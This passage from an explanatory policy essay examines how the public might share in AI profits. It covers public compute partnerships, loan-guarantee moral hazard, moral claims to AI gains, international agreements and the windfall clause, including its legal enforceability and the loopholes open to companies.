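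Companies have pledged far more than the government has awarded, but in the form of AI tools and computing credits. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that 11 partners committed $2.4 billion, including $1 billion from Nvidia and $200 million from OpenAI. A credit may cost the company much less than its stated value, especially if the computers would otherwise be idle. An industry executive explains in *Genesis Mission’s Unique Contracting Model Spurs Industry Contributions* (Host, 2026) that companies also hope for later revenue. A laboratory that spends two years building its work around one company's model is likely to become a paying customer.

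Genesis does not clearly oblige anyone to share results with the public. The order tells the Energy Secretary to arrange partnerships that "maximize public benefit" and to write policies on who owns and licenses the results. It also says it creates no right enforceable in court against the government or anyone else. Govly, a website that tracks public contracts, summarises the call for research teams as requiring "unlimited rights to data and AI models for the government". In federal contracting, unlimited rights normally let the government use, publish and pass on material as it likes. Such rights would let officials share a model with every hospital in the country without obliging them to do so.

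The Energy Department sets a more definite duty to share at its public research facilities, including its supercomputers. Scientists who intend to publish their results can use the facilities for free, while companies that want to keep their results secret pay the full cost. The duty is limited because a team can publish a paper about a model without releasing its weights.

The National AI Research Resource gives American researchers and teachers access to computing, data and models. The National Science Foundation started it as a pilot in January 2024, using existing agency budgets and donations from companies. A government task force had proposed spending $2.6 billion on it over six years. The pilot takes no shares in what its users build, so the public's return is the research and the training of people who could not otherwise afford the equipment.

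The United Kingdom has chosen to buy shares instead. In 2026 it launched a £500 million (about $675 million) sovereign AI fund to back domestic start-ups and reduce dependence on foreign AI, according to the Congressional Research Service. A venture fund profits if its companies grow and loses its money if they fail. The UK fund's entire budget would pay for only about six days of Anthropic's computing, so it can buy stakes in many small companies but not a meaningful share of a frontier developer. Chinese government funds have invested in AI companies for more than a decade, often with rights over company decisions.

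India may receive part-ownership of an AI company in exchange for public computing time. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, cites reports that the government could take a small stake in the developer Sarvam AI in return for public support.

### The dispute over a federal backstop

A loan guarantee costs the state money only if the borrower defaults, which makes it tempting and its cost easy to underestimate. OpenAI's finance chief raised the idea of federal loan guarantees in November 2025. Altman rejected them for data centres the next day, but said OpenAI had discussed them for American chip factories. The company had also asked the White House in October for another form of public money, an extension of the 35% tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres. That credit would be worth $3.5 billion on a $10 billion data centre, and the public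 would bear the cost even if the data centre made a large profit.

The White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, replied that there would be no federal bailout for AI. He wrote that the country had at least five major developers, and that if one failed, others would take its place. Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to White House officials that month seeking firmer assurances. Quartz quotes her warning that companies could take on debt and then "demand a taxpayer bailout when those bets go south".

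Sacks's argument is good if a single company fails because its models are worse than its rivals'. It is weaker if one failure sets off others. A government facing such a crash might rescue companies it had promised to let fail. Lenders know this, so even without a written guarantee they may charge less interest than the risk justifies.

Economists call the underlying problem moral hazard, which means taking more risk because someone else will bear part of the loss. Suppose Larkfield sets up a separate company to borrow $10 billion for a data centre. There is a 60% chance that the data centre earns $15 billion, and a 40% chance that it ends up worth only $2 billion. Ignoring interest, its expected value is:

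0.6 × $15 billion + 0.4 × $2 billion = $9.8 billion

That is less than the data centre costs, so nobody should build it. Without a guarantee, nobody would lend the money either. Lenders would need $15.3 billion in the good cases to make up for recovering only $2 billion in the bad ones, and that is more than the data centre would earn.

Now suppose the government guarantees the loan. Lenders are safe and put up the $10 billion. If the data centre succeeds, Larkfield repays them and keeps $5 billion. If it fails, Larkfield walks away from the separate company and the government pays the missing $8 billion. On average, Larkfield can expect to gain $3 billion and the government to lose $3.2 billion. The guarantee therefore gives Larkfield a strong incentive to build a data centre that is worth less, on average, than it costs.

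The government could prevent this by charging a $3.2 billion fee for the guarantee, which would wipe out Larkfield's expected gain. Taking a share of the profits instead would make a good investment fairer to taxpayers, but it cannot make a bad one worthwhile. Even if the government took the whole $5 billion whenever the data centre succeeded, it would receive only $3 billion on average, less than the fee.

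### Whether taxes, jobs and cheaper products are enough

Larkfield's expected profit in this example comes entirely at the public's expense, which illustrates the case against leaving the public with losses while others keep the gains. Kalash argues that governments should rule out automatic rescues and bargain for something in return whenever they provide support. That could be a warrant, a share of revenue, cheap computing for universities, or a duty to keep essential public services running if the company fails.

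According to Quartz, Warren worries that a government with a stake in OpenAI or Anthropic would have a strong incentive to rescue the company and go easy on safety regulation. Shares meant to compensate the public for risk could therefore expose it to more risk. This is a reason to be careful about state stakes in AI companies, though much depends on who holds the shares and what powers come with them.

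Others reply that the public already gets its return through taxes on profits and wages, construction jobs, and better, cheaper products. The tax argument is stronger than it may seem, because the treasury shares in the cost and the proceeds much as a shareholder would, without needing a seat on the board. When Larkfield deducts its $12 billion of chips at once, the treasury gives up 21% of the cost, or $2.52 billion. If the chips later bring in $30 billion after running costs, the treasury collects 21% of that, or $6.3 billion.

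A company that received special help pays tax at the same rate as a rival that received none. A government that taxes profits at 21% recovers a $1 billion grant through that tax only if the grant creates almost $4.8 billion of extra taxable profit. Companies also pay this tax only after they make profits, and not always in the country that supported them. Intel reported a loss for the first half of 2026, while the US government's shares in it were worth several times what the government had paid for them.

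Jobs count as a return on public money only if the workers would otherwise have been unemployed or worse paid, and a data centre needs far more people to build it than to run it. The strongest argument that the public benefits is cheaper products, since the price of using the models is falling rapidly for everyone. But users in countries that paid nothing benefit just as easily. People who use AI more also benefit more, while taxpayers who hardly use it would still have to help pay if a state guarantee were called in.

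## Who has a claim to the results, and to which results

A government can bargain for something in return when it lends an AI company money or grants it a permit. Most people have no such leverage, so their claim to a share has to rest on a moral argument. Iason Gabriel, who works at Google DeepMind, and Atoosa Kasirzadeh make the most ambitious one in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*. They argue that everyone in the world has a claim to benefit materially from technologies that transform society, but they leave open how much people should benefit and how. Other arguments support narrower claims, such as those of writers or taxpayers.

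### Collective knowledge and public research

Senator Bernie Sanders opens his 2026 bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, by arguing that the public should share in the wealth AI generates. He reasons that the public should share in the wealth from any public resource, and that AI is one because its value comes from "humanity's collective intelligence", including books, songs, computer code and conversations.

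The weak point is the claim that AI is a public resource. Sanders compares it with Alaska's oil, which funds a yearly dividend to residents. But training a model on a book, unlike selling a barrel of oil, leaves the book available to everyone else. Engineers also learn from other people's books, and nobody asks them for a share of their earnings. The philosopher Robert Nozick argued more generally that people who merely receive a benefit open to everyone do not normally have to pay for it.

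Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that AI developers do more than receive a benefit, because they gather public knowledge on an industrial scale and sell what they make from it. This answers Nozick but not the example of the engineer, who also uses books deliberately and for profit. A better reply is that a model trained on journalism can take readers away from journalists, whereas an engineer's bridges don't compete with the textbooks. That is a good reason to pay the people whose work a model competes with, but a much weaker reason to pay everyone.

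Taxpayers have a similar claim. They paid for much of the research behind AI and for the universities that trained the researchers, and people who pay for something essential to a valuable product deserve a return from it. One objection is that governments gave the research away on purpose, expecting to get the money back through economic growth and ordinary taxes.

But ordinary taxes don't always reach the people who paid. The Canadian government, for example, helped fund Geoffrey Hinton's work on neural networks in Toronto, but most of the companies that now profit from such networks are American. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh add that many people contribute for little reward, such as the miners who extract minerals for electronics and the teachers who preserve knowledge. Their point is fair, but it also applies to cars and televisions. It counts for more with AI only if AI's profits turn out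 to be far larger or its effects far wider.

### Shared risk and lucky fortunes

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) makes the simpler argument that everyone should share the benefits of AI development because everyone bears some of the risk. For instance, if somebody used a model to start an epidemic, people would die in countries where the model's developer had no customers or shareholders.

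But a risk seems to call for safety measures or compensation rather than a share of the profits. Suppose a factory gives each household downstream a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing a $10,000 house. The expected loss is $10 per household, whether the factory earns a million dollars or a billion. On this view, a company that earned large profits safely would owe the public nothing.

There are two good replies. First, compensation normally comes after the harm, but the worst disasters might leave no company to pay it and no court to order it, so people at risk can only rely on what they receive beforehand. Second, the households never agreed to the risk. If the fair price is what they would have demanded for their consent, it would probably rise with the factory's profits, because they would know how much the owner stood to gain.

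Another argument is that AI might create extreme profits, and it would be better for most of that money to go to people who need it more. Extreme profits depend partly on luck, such as which line of research happens to work, and extra money does little for people who are already very rich. Economists often assume that doubling anyone's income does them the same amount of good, which makes the value of an extra dollar proportional to 1 ÷ income. An extra dollar is then worth about 870,000 times as much to someone who lives on $1,145 a year as to someone who receives $1 billion a year. The $1,145 figure is the average income at which the World Bank stops classing a country as low-income.

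This reasoning applies equally to fortunes from oil, property or football, so it looks like an argument for taxing the rich rather than for a special duty on AI companies. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that other transfers could also make the world fairer, but point out that they aren't happening on the necessary scale. In their view, when governments fail to act, the duty passes to whoever is able to help. Another reason to treat AI separately is that its largest fortunes may not exist yet, so there is still time for an *ex ante* commitment.

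### The case for leaving the results with the owners

People who put money into AI may lose all of it, and outsiders who want part of the gains rarely offer to cover part of the losses. Suppose investors put $10 billion into the next model from Larkfield, the invented AI company, with a 10% chance of getting back $150 billion and a 90% chance of getting nothing. On average, they would get back $15 billion. The large payoff makes up for the likely loss, though it may look excessive to someone who considers only the successful case. If a sharing scheme took half of the $150 billion, the average would fall to $7.5 billion, less than they put in, and they would not invest.

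The same example shows that some sharing is possible. If the scheme took a fifth, investors would still receive $12 billion on average, and many would accept a 20% return. The need to attract investment therefore limits how much others can take, but it doesn't give investors a right to everything. If the industry already builds more than is good for society, as the BIS model of the AI race suggests, losing a little investment might be an improvement.

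An owner might also claim the results as property, regardless of the effect on future investment. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh conclude that inventors can deserve more than other people but cannot claim the exclusive benefit. The history of obstetric forceps shows why an exclusive claim is hard to accept. The Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, developed the forceps in the early 1600s and kept them secret for about a century to protect their business, while other doctors had no safe way to deliver many babies. After a Volvo engineer invented the modern seat belt in 1959, the company let its competitors use the design without paying royalties.

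A different objection is that users already receive most of the value. The economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators in American business kept only about 2.2% of the gains from their innovations between 1948 and 2001. *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, explains that the share is so small because innovators kept about 7% of the gain at first, and their profits then shrank by about 20% a year as rivals copied them or found something better. At that rate, the innovator's share is about 5.6% after one year and less than 1% after ten. Most of the remaining gains reached customers through lower prices.

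Nordhaus's 2.2% covers only profit above the normal return on an investment, so it understates what investors received in total. It is also an average. Drug companies with strong patents can keep much more than weather forecasters, whose knowledge is public. *Allocative Efficiency and the Returns to Innovation* (2026) estimates that society's return on research and development is either 2.62 or 6.24 times the private return, depending on the method. The private return would then be 38% or 16% of society's return, though these percentages measure something different from Nordhaus's.

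### Whether this would hold for AI that replaces labour

AI prices are falling so fast that developers could keep an even smaller share of the gain than the innovators Nordhaus studied. But O'Keefe warns that if a few firms came to dominate the market, they could keep prices high and move much of the gain from users to shareholders.

Some people may lose even if AI companies keep very little of the gains. Nordhaus divided the gains between innovators and everyone else, so we can't tell from his estimate who gains or loses within the second group. Suppose publishers pay 1,000 translators a total of $50 million a year, and AI can do the work equally well for $5 million. Competition keeps the AI company's profit close to zero, so publishers and their readers save $45 million. If the translators find other work at $30,000 each, they lose a total of $20 million and the country gains $25 million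 overall. If they find no work, they lose $50 million, which is more than everyone else saves.

Nordhaus also studied a period in which most displaced workers eventually found other jobs. If companies built AGI, many people might find no other work, and income would shift from workers to the owners of chips, data centres and power stations. Axios' *The AI boom belongs to capital, not workers* (2026) reports that the share of US income going to employees' pay and benefits fell from 58% in 1980 to 51.4% in the third quarter of 2025, while corporate profits rose from 7.2% to 11.7%. Most of those years came before modern AI, so other causes must explain much of the change.

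AI companies' profits might not be enough to compensate the workers who lose out. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) models an economy in which a single company sells AI that replaces some workers and helps others. When AI first becomes worth using, it is barely cheaper than the workers it replaces, so the company earns very little. As AI improves past that point, workers' losses in the model grow roughly in proportion to the improvement and profits grow roughly with its square, so going from 1% to 2% past it doubles losses and quadruples profits. Profits eventually overtake losses, but until then even a 100% tax on profits could not fully compensate the displaced workers. A scheme that shares only extreme profits would therefore probably start too late to help the first people who lose their jobs.

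### Testing the claims on one farmer

The arguments favour different people. A hypothetical maize farmer lives on $800 a year in an African country with no AI industry. Larkfield gives away a tenth of its $15 billion yearly profit, or $1.5 billion. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) reports that some of the largest known training datasets contain as much text as about 128 million books, a figure that helps in working out what authors would receive. The number of displaced workers in the table is an assumption.

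| Who has the claim | Main reason | Amount | What the farmer gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors of training data | Developers used their work | $12 per book's worth of text | Almost certainly nothing |
| The host country's 340 million residents | They paid for research | $4 each | Nothing |
| One million displaced workers | AI took their jobs | $1,500 each | Nothing, unless AI cuts her income |
| All 8.3 billion people | They share the risk | 18 cents each | 18 cents |
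| The 700 million people in extreme poverty | They need the money most | $2 each | $2 |

The collective knowledge argument only weakly supports the farmer's claim, since she may never have published anything. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh consider farmers, fishers and people on remote islands, and reply that because nobody can trace every contribution to human knowledge, the practical solution is to let everyone benefit. This is a reason to keep the scheme simple, but it doesn't show that the farmer contributed anything. Their alternative argument treats natural resources as humanity's common property, which would give her a claim to part of the value of the minerals in the chips, but many people would reject that premise.

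She qualifies under the argument from shared risk without any such difficulty. She also qualifies under the argument from need, and would receive eleven times as much because everyone who is better off is left out. None of these sums would change her life. But if an AI company made a profit of $1 trillion a year and gave away half, she would receive about $60 if the money were divided equally among everyone, and about $714, almost as much as she now earns, if it were divided among the very poor. At that scale, the choice of beneficiaries could matter more to her than whether the company gave away a quarter of its profits or half.

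Most current proposals would give her nothing directly. Sanders writes in his bill's findings that the wealth from AI "must benefit humanity", but the bill would make direct payments only to people in the United States. Gardels reports in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* that OpenAI's own 2026 proposal for a public wealth fund promises a stake to "every citizen". O'Keefe's political explanation is that governments tend to spend tax money on their own voters. National schemes work for a country with a large AI company to tax. The farmer's government has none, so being free to create a scheme would do little for her.

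### Money, access, computing power and control

Dennis and colleagues distinguish three things that companies or governments can share: the financial proceeds of AI, access to AI systems, and the resources for developing AI, such as computing power, data and skilled people. Control over what companies build can also be shared.

Cash is the most flexible, because the farmer could spend it on fertiliser, school fees or a phone, even if she had no interest in AI. But someone has to get it to her. If the money goes through her government, officials may keep it, and if a foreign organisation pays her directly, the government may object to outsiders deciding who in the country gets what.

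Access to a model is more useful when more people can afford it and connect to it. Dennis and colleagues estimate that in January 2025, moderate use of a leading model through its paid programming interface cost about $18 a month, or 17% of monthly GDP per person in Ethiopia. If prices have since fallen at the average rate of 13-fold a year, answers of the same quality would now cost about 13 cents a month. Internet access is harder to provide. A study of sub-Saharan Africa cited in the same report found that 47% of city dwellers had internet access but only 12% of people in rural areas did, so a mobile phone mast would probably help rural people more than a discount on the model.

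Markets may provide much of this access without any sharing scheme. The leading chatbots were available in most countries by 2025, and companies have their own reasons to look for customers in growing economies. According to Gardels, OpenAI also argues that taking part in the AI economy should depend on having useful, affordable AI, not the most powerful models. That is probably true for advice on maize, but less so for defence against cyberattacks.

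Computing power and know-how would go to developers first. They would help the farmer only if developers built something for her, such as a tool that recognises crop diseases and answers in her language. Foreign companies have little reason to build it for such a small market. But Dennis and colleagues warn that each resource is of little use without the others. Chips are wasted in a country with too few engineers, and engineers often leave. Only about a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India reportedly stayed there in 2022.

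Countries that want these resources often want independence as well, which Dennis and colleagues call technological self-determination. A gift can leave a country more dependent than before if the donor requires it to run everything on the donor's cloud service, or suddenly withdraws computing power that its hospitals have come to rely on. Votes on a company's board, or a right to approve how it uses local data, would give the farmer's government some protection, but they would be worth little to the farmer if the government used them only for its own purposes.

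### How sharing can spread dangerous capabilities

Some ways of sharing AI also make it easier to do harm. Dennis and colleagues describe two ways this could happen. Wider access gives more people the chance to misuse a model, for example to develop a biological weapon or to spy on a population. Sharing computing power and know-how also creates more competitors, and developers who fear losing customers may shorten their safety tests. The harm could be worst in poorer countries, which have less money to respond to an epidemic or a cyberattack, so the farmer could lose more from a badly designed scheme than she gains.

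The danger depends on what recipients get. Cash doesn't give anyone a new weapon, although a government could spend it on chips. A company that keeps the model on its own computers can block a user who asks for help with a pathogen, but if it publishes the weights, anyone can remove the safeguards. Cloud companies can also check whether a customer is using donated computing power to train a high-risk model.

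These safeguards also make access less dependable for the people they are supposed to help. A company that can cut off a terrorist can do the same to a whole country, and its own government may tell it to during a trade dispute. Published weights are both the most dependable thing to give the farmer's country and the most dangerous, because the giver cannot take them back. Sharing older models avoids much of this conflict, because many of their weights are already public and helping the farmer use one adds little to the danger.

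Sharing could also make countries more or less likely to race each other. A country that expects to receive part of the benefits has less reason to take risks to win. But if it receives the technology itself, it may come close enough to the leader to think it can win, and join a race it would otherwise have stayed out of. For this reason, sharing money and finished services again looks safer than sharing chips and training methods.

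### What governments have agreed

Governments accepted a general right to benefit from science long before modern AI. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 includes a right to share in scientific advancement and its benefits, and it protects the interests of inventors and authors. The declaration is not a treaty, but the 1966 International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights is. The covenant contains a similar right and binds the countries that have ratified it, which do not include the United States. It doesn't specify what share of an AI company's profits or computers anyone should receive, so the farmer could hardly use it to claim one.

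Recent agreements on AI are more specific but don't require anyone to share. India's AI Impact Summit in February 2026 ended with the New Delhi Declaration, which 88 countries endorsed, including the United States (ThePrint, *AI Summit ends with 88 nations adopting New Delhi Declaration*, 2026). In the text published by India's Ministry of External Affairs, governments recognise the importance of making AI resources more affordable so that all countries can develop and use AI. They also "take note" of a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, which they describe as voluntary and non-binding. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) found the week strong on investment and weaker on binding commitments.

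Countries can discuss the subject at the United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026 with delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Its mandate, quoted in Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*, is to discuss cooperation, exchange lessons and help close digital divides. The mandate doesn't include collecting money or ordering companies to open their models. The meeting produced a summary in which its two chairs stressed that developing countries need the capacity to build and govern AI as well as access to it.

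In the written submissions before the meeting, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most others put safety first, according to the ITU (2026), the UN's telecommunications agency. The South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, asked in its *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance, July 2026* (2026) for financing and measurable progress. It has good reason to ask for more than promises, because in 2023 only five of 31 rich countries exceeded the long-standing UN target of giving 0.7% of national income in foreign aid, as Dennis and colleagues note.

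Countries get firmer commitments when they have something to trade. Under the Nagoya Protocol, a treaty on biological diversity, countries that provide genetic resources can negotiate for a share of what others earn from them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* describes this, roughly, as a payment for those resources. In AI, a government could offer minerals, cheap electricity, or a promise to follow safety rules and restrict exports of chips. Dennis and colleagues suggest a bargain of the last kind, in which countries receive access to AI if they help control its risks. The farmer's country would have a stronger bargaining position if it had copper or a suitable site for data centres, but neither is related to how much she needs the money.

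## The windfall clause: a promise to give away extreme profits

A company can promise to share its profits without waiting for a treaty or a tax. The most detailed plan for such a promise is the windfall clause, which O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020. A company that adopted it would sign a contract to donate part of any profits far beyond what companies have earned so far.

### Who signs, who pays and who receives

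The contract is between a company that builds or uses advanced AI and a distributor, an organisation that receives the money and spends it or passes it on. Each year they compare the company's worldwide profit before income tax with gross world product (GWP), the GDP of the whole world. If AI made the world economy five times larger, a trillion-dollar profit would be less exceptional, and the company would owe less on it.

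The rates work like income tax brackets, so each applies only to the profit within its bracket. O'Keefe and colleagues offer these rates as an illustration and expect others to improve on them. The table applies them to a company with a yearly profit of $3 trillion, or 2.5% of GWP, which is now roughly $120 trillion.

| Share of GWP | In dollars | Rate | Profit in the bracket | Amount owed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
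| Up to 0.1% | Up to $120 billion | 0% | $120 billion | $0 |
| 0.1–1% | $120 billion to $1.2 trillion | 1% | $1.08 trillion | $10.8 billion |
| 1–10% | $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion | 20% | $1.8 trillion | $360 billion |
| Over 10% | Over $12 trillion | 50% | $0 | $0 |
| Total | | | $3 trillion | $370.8 billion |

The company would give away 12.4% of its profit. Larkfield, the invented AI company, would owe nothing on its $15 billion profit. In 2018, only Saudi Aramco would have owed anything. Apple's profit, about 0.06% of GWP, was too small. Some technology companies have probably passed the first threshold since then, but one that earned $200 billion would owe 1% of the $80 billion above the threshold, or $800 million.

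The 1% bracket is there mainly for practice. Small early payments would give both sides experience with the arrangement and make it harder for the company to argue later that it never meant to be bound.

O'Keefe and colleagues sketch three possible distributors. One is a fund whose expert managers pay for whatever improves human welfare most per dollar. Another is a trust that belongs equally to everyone alive. A third pays teams to use AI on the United Nations' development goals, such as ending hunger. If the trust paid out the whole $370.8 billion, the maize farmer from the earlier example would receive about $45 a year. If the fund gave cash only to the 700 million people in extreme poverty, she would receive about $530. The fund's charter could give an outside organisation the right to sue managers who misuse the money.

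### Why a company might sign early

The main attraction is the low expected cost. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a company in 2019 with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060, which would oblige it to give away $488 billion every year from then on. Discounting at 10% a year, they put the expected cost of signing at $649 million. For comparison, the largest corporate donor of 2015, Gilead Sciences, gave $447 million.

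That estimate depends heavily on when the windfall is likely to come. Suppose that a leading developer in 2026 sees a 10% chance of earning $3 trillion a year, starting in ten years. At the same discount rate, signing would cost it:

0.1 × $370.8 billion × (1/1.1<sup>10</sup> + 1/1.1<sup>11</sup> + …) ≈ $157 billion

So the clause is cheap mainly for companies that don't expect to pay. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that a company should become less willing to sign as its prospects improve, which is why they called their project time-sensitive.

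In return, the company would gain goodwill among customers and staff. In one study, companies with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid wages 38% lower than those with a poor one, though such companies may differ in other ways. Governments might also be slower to seize or heavily tax a company that had promised to share its profits. These benefits would begin as soon as the company signed, long before any large payment.

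Companies have offered to give away profits to protect themselves politically before. Union Minière, a mining company in the Belgian Congo, made huge profits from uranium during the development of the atomic bomb. In 1946, worried about criticism and nationalisation, it offered the colonial government a cheque for social welfare worth between $22 million and $109 million in 2015 dollars. The governor turned it down because he did not want to draw attention to how much the company had earned.

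Signing could also put a company at a disadvantage, because investors may prefer a rival that keeps all its profits. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest paying the distributor in non-voting shares and giving new investors a prior claim on any windfall. That would help the company raise money, but if it raised enough this way, little might be left for the distributor.

### Whether directors are allowed to agree

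Directors must act in their company's interests, so a shareholder might sue them for promising to give away billions. O'Keefe and colleagues focus on Delaware law, because many large American companies are registered there. Delaware courts rarely second-guess business decisions, and no American court in modern times has struck down a company's charitable gift. But gifts must be reasonable, and Delaware judges take guidance from the tax code, which lets companies deduct donations of up to 10% of their taxable income. A payment of 12.4% of profit would probably exceed that limit.

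They answer that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day of signing. They compare the promise with the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when investors valued the company at only $100 million. The options later brought Zuckerberg more than $5.3 billion before tax, but they were probably reasonable pay when Facebook granted them. Shareholders would also have only about three years from the signing to sue, so a challenge after the windfall arrived would probably come too late.

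This argument works well for a company that signs when a windfall is unlikely. But directors who made a pledge with an expected cost of $157 billion would need to show benefits on a similar scale, and it is hard to see how goodwill alone could be worth that much.

### Whether the clause could make an AI race safer

Companies might also sign to protect themselves from a dangerous race. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds the clause to an older mathematical model of companies competing to build transformative AI. Each company has a random level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a company down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability of avoiding a disaster that would leave everyone with nothing.

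If there is no disaster, the winner receives 1 and each loser receives 1 − *e*. The number *e*, which the model calls enmity, is 0 if a rival's victory is as good as one's own and 1 if it is as bad as a disaster. Under the clause, the winner donates a fraction *τ* of the prize, and all the companies value what it donates at 1 − *d* times what it would be worth to the winner. If *s* is the winner's safety, the expected payoffs are:

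winner: *s* × (1 − *τd*)

loser: *s* × [(1 − *τ*)(1 − *e*) + *τ*(1 − *d*)]

If the winner donates the whole prize (*τ* = 1), the winner and losers receive the same amount. No company gains by skimping on safety to win, so every company chooses full safety.

In the main example, two companies compete, *e* is 0.5 and the maximum capability is 2. Without a clause, the model gives a 23% chance of disaster. If both companies pledge the whole prize, the risk disappears, and both gain on average as long as a donated dollar is worth at least 58 cents to them. With five companies, the risk without a clause rises to 45%, and the companies gain on average from pledging even if a donated dollar is worth only 33 cents to them. Bova and colleagues therefore conclude that companies have more reason to sign when competition is more dangerous.

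But valuing a donated dollar at 58 cents, or even 33, is a lot to expect of a company whose investors want a return. The large gain in safety also depends on giving away far more than O'Keefe's brackets would require. If the winner gave away only 12.4% of the prize and valued donated dollars at 60 cents, the risk in the two-company example would fall from 23% to about 21%.

Bova and colleagues also assume the clause takes effect only if every competitor signs. This protects each company from giving up profits alone, but it lets any one company block the arrangement. In practice, American and Chinese developers would all have to agree.

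They find that companies would rarely want to leave the clause after learning who is ahead. This holds for a leader with a narrow lead. If it could win with at most 60% safety and valued a donated dollar at 50 cents, a clause that took 57% of the prize would make full safety its best choice and raise its expected payoff from 0.60 to 0.71. But a leader with a wide lead can be fully safe and still win, so the clause only costs it money. In the two-company example, the leader's lead is this wide 56% of the time, so the finding looks too optimistic.

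### How a company could avoid paying

Moving profits to another company in the same group is probably the easiest trick to prevent. The contract can bind the parent company and count the profits of all its subsidiaries, wherever they earn them. Paying the money out to shareholders first shouldn't work either, because a company has to allow for its debts before it pays dividends.

It is harder to stop a developer from lowering its profit by spending the money. At the 20% rate, each extra $500 billion spent on research would cut the payment by $100 billion, and the developer could always train a larger model. Spending on data centres reduces profit more slowly, unless the company assumes a short lifespan for its chips. The company could also pay enormous bonuses. Outside shareholders would object to losing $500 billion to save $100 billion, but managers who owned most of the company might not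 mind.

O'Keefe and colleagues leave the accounting rules for reinvestment to later work. They suggest the clause could use the company's market value instead of its profit, because managers who pushed the share price down would anger shareholders. The company might then have to pay in a year when it made no profit.

A company might also sell its AI to a buyer that had not signed the clause. O'Keefe and colleagues think this would rarely make sense, because the sale price would count as profit. John Bridge, then a law student, describes a way around this in *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*. Suppose a large shareholder in company A secretly believes one division will soon earn a windfall. The shareholder gets A to transfer the division to company B, which has no windfall clause, in return for shares in B. Company A then gives those shares to its shareholders. Those shareholders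 still own part of the future windfall, but A reports only what the division seemed to be worth on the day of the transfer.

Finally, the company could try to change the contract, which would be easy if it had chosen the distributor's managers. O'Keefe and colleagues would also let a signatory ask an independent body to cancel the obligation if a well-designed tax replaces it. This would avoid charging the company twice, but it would also give the company a strong incentive to influence the body's decision.

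A company that owed money under the clause could pay for a very thorough search for loopholes. In *Jan Leike on the Windfall Clause* (2020), the AI researcher argues that a company with yearly profits of $11 trillion could rationally spend up to $10 trillion on lawyers to escape the clause for one year. Under O'Keefe's brackets, it would owe only about $2 trillion, so it should spend no more than that. Even so, if drafting the clause had a budget of $10 million, a company that owed $370.8 billion could spend 37,000 times as much to escape it. Leike doubts that any court has seen a case in which one side outspent the other by much more than a thousand to one.

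One reader replied that extra spending on lawyers eventually stops helping, because the result depends on the judge and the evidence. That is probably right about a trial, but less reassuring about planning, where a company needs to find only one loophole. O'Keefe and colleagues propose that the company pay the distributor's legal fees and that the distributor have access to any AI that gives the company an advantage in court.

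### What a court would order

If the company had earned the windfall and refused to pay, the distributor could sue, and the amount owed would be fairly easy to work out. Bridge is more worried about a company that breaks the contract before the profits arrive, for example by moving its AI elsewhere. English courts normally award damages that put the injured party where it would have been if the other side had kept its promise. When a loss depends on uncertain events, the courts estimate the chances, but they ignore a chance that is only "remote speculation". A judge who thought it absurd that a company might earn 1% of GWP could therefore award almost nothing.

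Judges may be less sceptical now than when Bridge wrote. A developer that had persuaded lenders to back $1.4 trillion of infrastructure, the amount OpenAI planned to spend, would struggle to persuade a judge that very large profits were implausible. Still, the 20% rate starts at an annual profit of $1.2 trillion, and the distributor would have to prove that a particular piece of software was likely to earn that much.

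The company might break the contract even if the distributor has a good case. Suppose Larkfield owes $370.8 billion and thinks there is a 60% chance a court would make it pay in full. Breaking the contract would then cost it about $222 billion on average, plus legal fees, which is almost $150 billion less than it owes. Lawyers call this efficient breach. The calculation leaves out the damage to Larkfield's reputation, but that damage would have to exceed the saving to change the result.

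A court can also order a company to keep its promise, which lawyers call specific performance. Bridge explains that English courts will not do so if the other side gave nothing in return for the promise, or if the order would make the company break a contract with a buyer who acted in good faith. They may also refuse because the clause promises money, for which damages normally seem good enough. The company could reduce this risk by promising a special class of shares instead, since courts are more willing to order a company to hand over something that nobody can buy elsewhere. The distributor should also give something in return, such as publicising the company's pledge.

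In comments on Bridge's draft, O'Keefe suggested that both sides state in the contract that a windfall is not remote speculation. Bridge thinks an English court would probably reject this as an excessive penalty. O'Keefe also suggested that a court might undo a transfer meant to cheat the distributor. That would work only if the buyer had paid much less than the AI was worth, which is hard to prove before the AI has earned anything. Bridge's analysis covers only English law. He recommended that an experienced barrister check it, but he shelved the project in 2023.

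### Whether anyone has signed, and the Windfall Trust

No AI company appears to have signed a windfall clause as of December 2026. OpenAI helped fund the 2020 report and once capped its investors' profits, but the cap was part of its own company structure, not a contract with an outside distributor.

The Windfall Trust, a nonprofit named after the idea, has moved away from the clause. It grew out of a project at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced technology and began turning the project into a separate organisation in late 2024. The institute's *The Windfall Trust* describes a fund that would give everyone on earth a share and make its first payments to the people most at risk.

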